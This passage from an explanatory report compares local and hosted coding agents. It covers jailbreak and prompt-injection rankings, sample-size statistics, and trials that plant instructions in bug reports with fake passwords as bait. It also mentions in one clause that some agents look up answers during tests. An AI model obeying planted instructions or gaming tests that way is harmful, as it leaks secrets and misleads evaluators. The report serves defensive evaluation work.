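| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.6 | 50.2 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9 | 35.3 | 40 of 63 |

The public benchmarks barely distinguish the first three models. Each refused at least 96% of the prompts in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and almost no public jailbreak worked on any of them. A buyer learns little from a high score when most good models score near 100%.

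The second score separates the models better, but in a category of 12 attacks, one more successful attack moves the category score by about eight points. Claude's one failure and Nemotron's two in the jailbreak category are therefore no evidence of a difference between them. The gap between Claude's and Kimi's totals is unlikely to be due to chance.

Part of that gap may arise because the testers counted an attack as successful even if a secret appeared only in the model's written reasoning, and Anthropic withholds Claude's raw reasoning. Claude also had its provider's safeguards, which Ubicloud considers the most likely cause of the gap but did not test separately. All four models ran on outside companies' servers, so the study didn't test private inference.

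Ubicloud recommends purpose-built guards for open-weight models and names them as a possible next step for its own work, so it has an interest in the result. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, helped conduct and write the study, which ranked Opus 4.8 first. The advice to guard a model's reasoning as carefully as its answers is still sound, because an operator who shows or forwards that reasoning could leak a password that the final answer leaves out.

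F5 Labs, the research group of a company that sells AI testing and protection, publishes two monthly rankings. CASI measures resistance to common jailbreaks and planted instructions, and ARS measures resistance to longer attacks on agents. In July 2026, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 91 on ARS but 58 on CASI. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored 90 on ARS and 31 on CASI. Both models did poorly on F5's measure of general performance, so some attacks may have failed only because the models couldn't finish them, as with gpt-oss-120b.

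GLM-5.2 scored 47 on CASI, against 81 for the largest Qwen3.5 model that F5 mentions and 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 fairly robust, but compared it with DeepSeek and Kimi. A buyer who relied on one of these sources might reject a model that the other favours. Rankings like these can help a company draw up a shortlist, but they are weak grounds for a final choice.

### How many tests are enough?

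CAISI's cyber set has 30 harmful requests. A model with a true failure rate of 10% would still have about a 4% chance of answering none of them (0.9³⁰). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule: if nothing has gone wrong in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 30 requests, that is 10%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 requests with no failures.

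Comparing two options usually takes more tests. For failure rates *p* and *q*, the number needed for each option is roughly:

tests per option = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 tests for each option (7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025), while telling 10% from 30% takes only about 60. A small company can therefore detect a large difference in a week or two but will probably miss a small one.

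These formulas assume independent tests. Running ten tasks 30 times each is much less informative than running 300 different tasks, because a model that misunderstands one task may fail it every time. To estimate uncertainty in benchmark scores, CAISI recommends statistical models that can separate variation between tasks from variation between runs. It also helps to give both options the same tasks, so that neither gets an easier set.

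Even 300 clean results are weak evidence of safety against an attacker who keeps trying, because the formula applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker will look for a different kind. For rare but very damaging failures, limits on what the agent can reach are better protection than a test score.

### A trial on the organisation's own code

The organisation first lists the options its rules allow. If it cannot send its secret code to a provider, it can still run the hosted model on a public project that resembles its own. This gives a rough estimate of how much the restriction lowers code quality.

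Suppose a team tests the options on 120 bugs and features picked at random from last year's finished work. For each one, it restores a copy of the repository to its state before the change and hides the tests that the accepted solution passed. It also removes later commits and blocks web access, because some agents look up the answer. Solutions from a private repository are unlikely to be in the models' training data.

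Next, the team gives every option the same harness, instructions, permissions and time limit. The company should run the local option at the precision it can afford and with the guard model it intends to use.

A shared harness may put Claude at a disadvantage, so the team can also test Claude in Claude Code, with the same permissions. Peng and colleagues suggest using such combinations to separate the model's effect from the harness's. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed model's filter is harder to separate from the model. This is a serious problem for a scientist but a smaller one for a buyer, who gets the model and filter together.

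The team then runs the options in random order and measures five things.

| Measure | How to test it | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | Run the hidden tests, then give the code to a reviewer who doesn't know which model wrote it | Failed tasks and hours of repair |
| Vulnerabilities | Include tasks that involve logins, permissions and database queries; scan and review the results | Flaws among the solutions that work |
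| Hijacking | Plant instructions in copies of bug reports and package documentation, with fake passwords as bait | Harmful actions attempted, and those that nothing blocked |
| Wrong refusals | Use real requests from the security team and ordinary requests with alarming words | Refusals, switches to a weaker model and tasks stopped midway |
| Alert load | Pass the harmless runs through the planned monitoring | False alarms and the hours needed to review them |

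The hijacking tests take the most preparation. CAISI has used AgentDojo, an open-source framework, but the framework's four settings are an office workspace, travel, Slack and banking, so a software company has to write scenarios for its own repositories and tools. The company should also give a tester the same number of hours to attack each option, because testing only with published attacks can make a model look safer than it is.

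Running 120 tasks three times on each of two options produces 720 runs. That is too many for people to check, though the hidden tests can check them all. Reviewing one solution per task and option means reading 240 solutions, which takes 60 hours at 15 minutes each.

The results may still be unclear. Suppose the local model fails 18% of the 120 tasks and the hosted model fails 10%, with one run per task. The difference is eight percentage points, but a simple 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 17 points, which includes zero. The team could add tasks or decide that other measures matter more. It should set a limit for each measure before it sees any results, because four good scores can produce an acceptable average despite one unacceptable weakness.

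A trial with developers can measure how much time people spend correcting an agent, which a test on old tasks can't. Peng and colleagues propose a crossover trial. Half of the developers, chosen at random, start with the API and the other half start with the local model, then they swap. This keeps differences in skill from favouring one option and reduces the effect of learning.

The company should record completed work and repair time as well as asking developers for their opinions. Peng and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed they were faster.

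The organisation needs to repeat the tests whenever the model, precision, harness, system prompt or guard changes. A hosted model can change without the customer's knowledge, so a monthly check on a fixed subset of the tests is also sensible. Michaelov and colleagues cite a prime-number recognition task on which results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between versions released three months apart. A subset of 30 tasks would detect a drop that large but not a slow decline.

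Organisations that want a more formal procedure can look at a draft from NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft's four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's aims.

### Three organisations and what decides each case

The following organisations are invented, but their restrictions are common.

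A defence contractor that writes control software on machines with no outside connection can't use any remote service, even one that stores nothing. If it also can't get an approved closed model installed on site this year, it has to choose an open-weight model, and its contracts may exclude models from some Chinese developers.

The contractor's trial should compare the local model with developers working without an agent, because the contractor can't use a frontier API. If fixing the agent's code takes more time than the agent saves, the contractor can limit the model to explaining code and drafting tests. Otherwise it can let the agent write code, with a person reviewing every change, since a closed network doesn't stop a backdoor from reaching the finished product.

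The contractor also has to keep each project's code separate. Peng and colleagues warn that a shared server holds different departments' code in the same memory and logs, and may reuse stored text from earlier requests. If staff on one project are not allowed to see another's code, separate servers are safer.

A bank's rules may forbid outsiders to store its code but allow them to process it. A frontier API with zero data retention (ZDR) can satisfy such rules if ZDR covers every function that the harness uses. The bank still needs the contract terms that financial regulators require. If it prefers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its lawyers must first decide whether a cloud account that the bank rents counts as outside storage.

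F5 Labs lists finance, defence and healthcare as fields whose most sensitive data may be unable to leave the network. This bank has no such restriction, so running its own model would give up the provider's safeguards for a benefit it doesn't need. It should choose the hosted model unless its trial shows that the local one is as good on its payment code. It should also keep a tested open-weight model in reserve, because a provider can withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from its newest models, as Anthropic did when it changed its terms in June.

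**A small firm with trade secrets and no security team.** The firm has ten developers and a valuable method for planning delivery routes. No law or client contract forbids it from using an outside provider. The deciding fact is that nobody at the firm can maintain a model server and respond to its alerts.

The cost of support staff isn't necessarily an obstacle. Peng and colleagues allowed about $30 per developer each month, dividing one engineer's monthly cost of $3,125 among 100 developers. With ten developers, the cost would be about $310 each, at Taiwanese wages. But one engineer can't be on call every night, and a badly configured server could expose the code the firm wanted to protect.

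A frontier API under business terms is therefore the better choice. The firm should use company accounts, restrict the agent's permissions, and keep the route-planning method in a repository that the agent can't open. ZDR isn't clearly an improvement, because the provider couldn't review past requests if someone stole a login. The firm has no security team to do that review itself, so it might reasonably accept 30 days' storage of its less secret code.

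If the firm later wants an agent to work on the secret method, it will have to accept a provider's terms for that code too, or pay someone to run a local model.

### Splitting work between local and hosted models

Many organisations have both secret and ordinary code, so they could use a local model for the secret code and a hosted model for the rest. Most research on dividing work between models sorts the work by difficulty. *SynConfRoute* (2026) tries to identify the code-completion requests that a small local model can handle. The simulation by Peng and colleagues sends larger changes to Claude. Neither rule protects secrets, because a difficult request may contain the most valuable code.

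Automatic escalation is particularly risky. Peng and colleagues propose a gateway that starts routine tasks on the local model and passes them to a public API after more than three failed attempts to fix them. In a company with secret code, that rule would send out the code for the tasks its own model couldn't solve. The gateway must check whether the code may leave the company before it routes a task by difficulty.

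Sending secret work to the hosted model is a much worse mistake than sending ordinary work to the local model. The company may get worse code from the local model, but it cannot undo disclosing a secret to another company.

A classifier that judges each request separately is likely to send out a secret request sooner or later. Suppose it sends out one in every 1,000 secret requests. If its errors are independent, a task with 200 secret requests has an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of leaking at least one.

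A fixed rule for each repository is safer. The company lists the repositories whose code may be sent to the hosted model, and everything else stays local, including any task that involves both kinds of code. The hosted agent works in a separate workspace with no credentials for the secret repositories. If the local server fails, work on secret code waits instead of moving to the API. The company can also plant a distinctive fake identifier in each secret repository and block any outgoing request that contains it. This catches some mistakes, such as a copied file, but not a developer's description of the same code.

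### Asking a hosted model for advice

A local agent can also ask a stronger hosted model for help without sending it the repository. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified with a local model of nine billion parameters. When the local model had no special training, its questions to the hosted model, DeepSeek-V3.2, contained an average of 4.42 private names or file paths.

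The researchers then trained the local model to ask questions that describe parts of the code by their role, such as "a cache key for each user", instead of by name. They kept a rewritten question for training only if it revealed fewer private names and the agent still completed the repair after reading the answer.

| Set-up | Problems solved | Private names or paths per question |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no outside help | 25.3% | None sent |
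| Untrained model, unrestricted questions | 24.6% | 4.42 |
| Untrained model, with software that masks names | 25.0% | 0.97 |
| Trained model, no outside help | 36.2% | None sent |
| Trained model, with outside help | 37.6% | 1.20 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the training, since outside help added only 1.4 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the adviser, the trained model solved 40.6%. An organisation could first try training its local model on successful repairs. If it does this on its own machines, it sends nothing out.

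Jiang and colleagues also tried instructing the untrained model to protect private information. The model asked for help less often, but each question revealed as much as before. A company that counted only total leaks would have wrongly concluded that the questions had become safer, so it should record both how often the agent asks and what each question contains.

The trained model's questions still revealed some names and short pieces of code, and the researchers did not measure what a provider could infer from the rest. The defence contractor cannot use this arrangement, which requires a connection. The small firm might accept it for most of its work, but a question about why one step of its route-planning method fails could reveal the method even if it names no variables.
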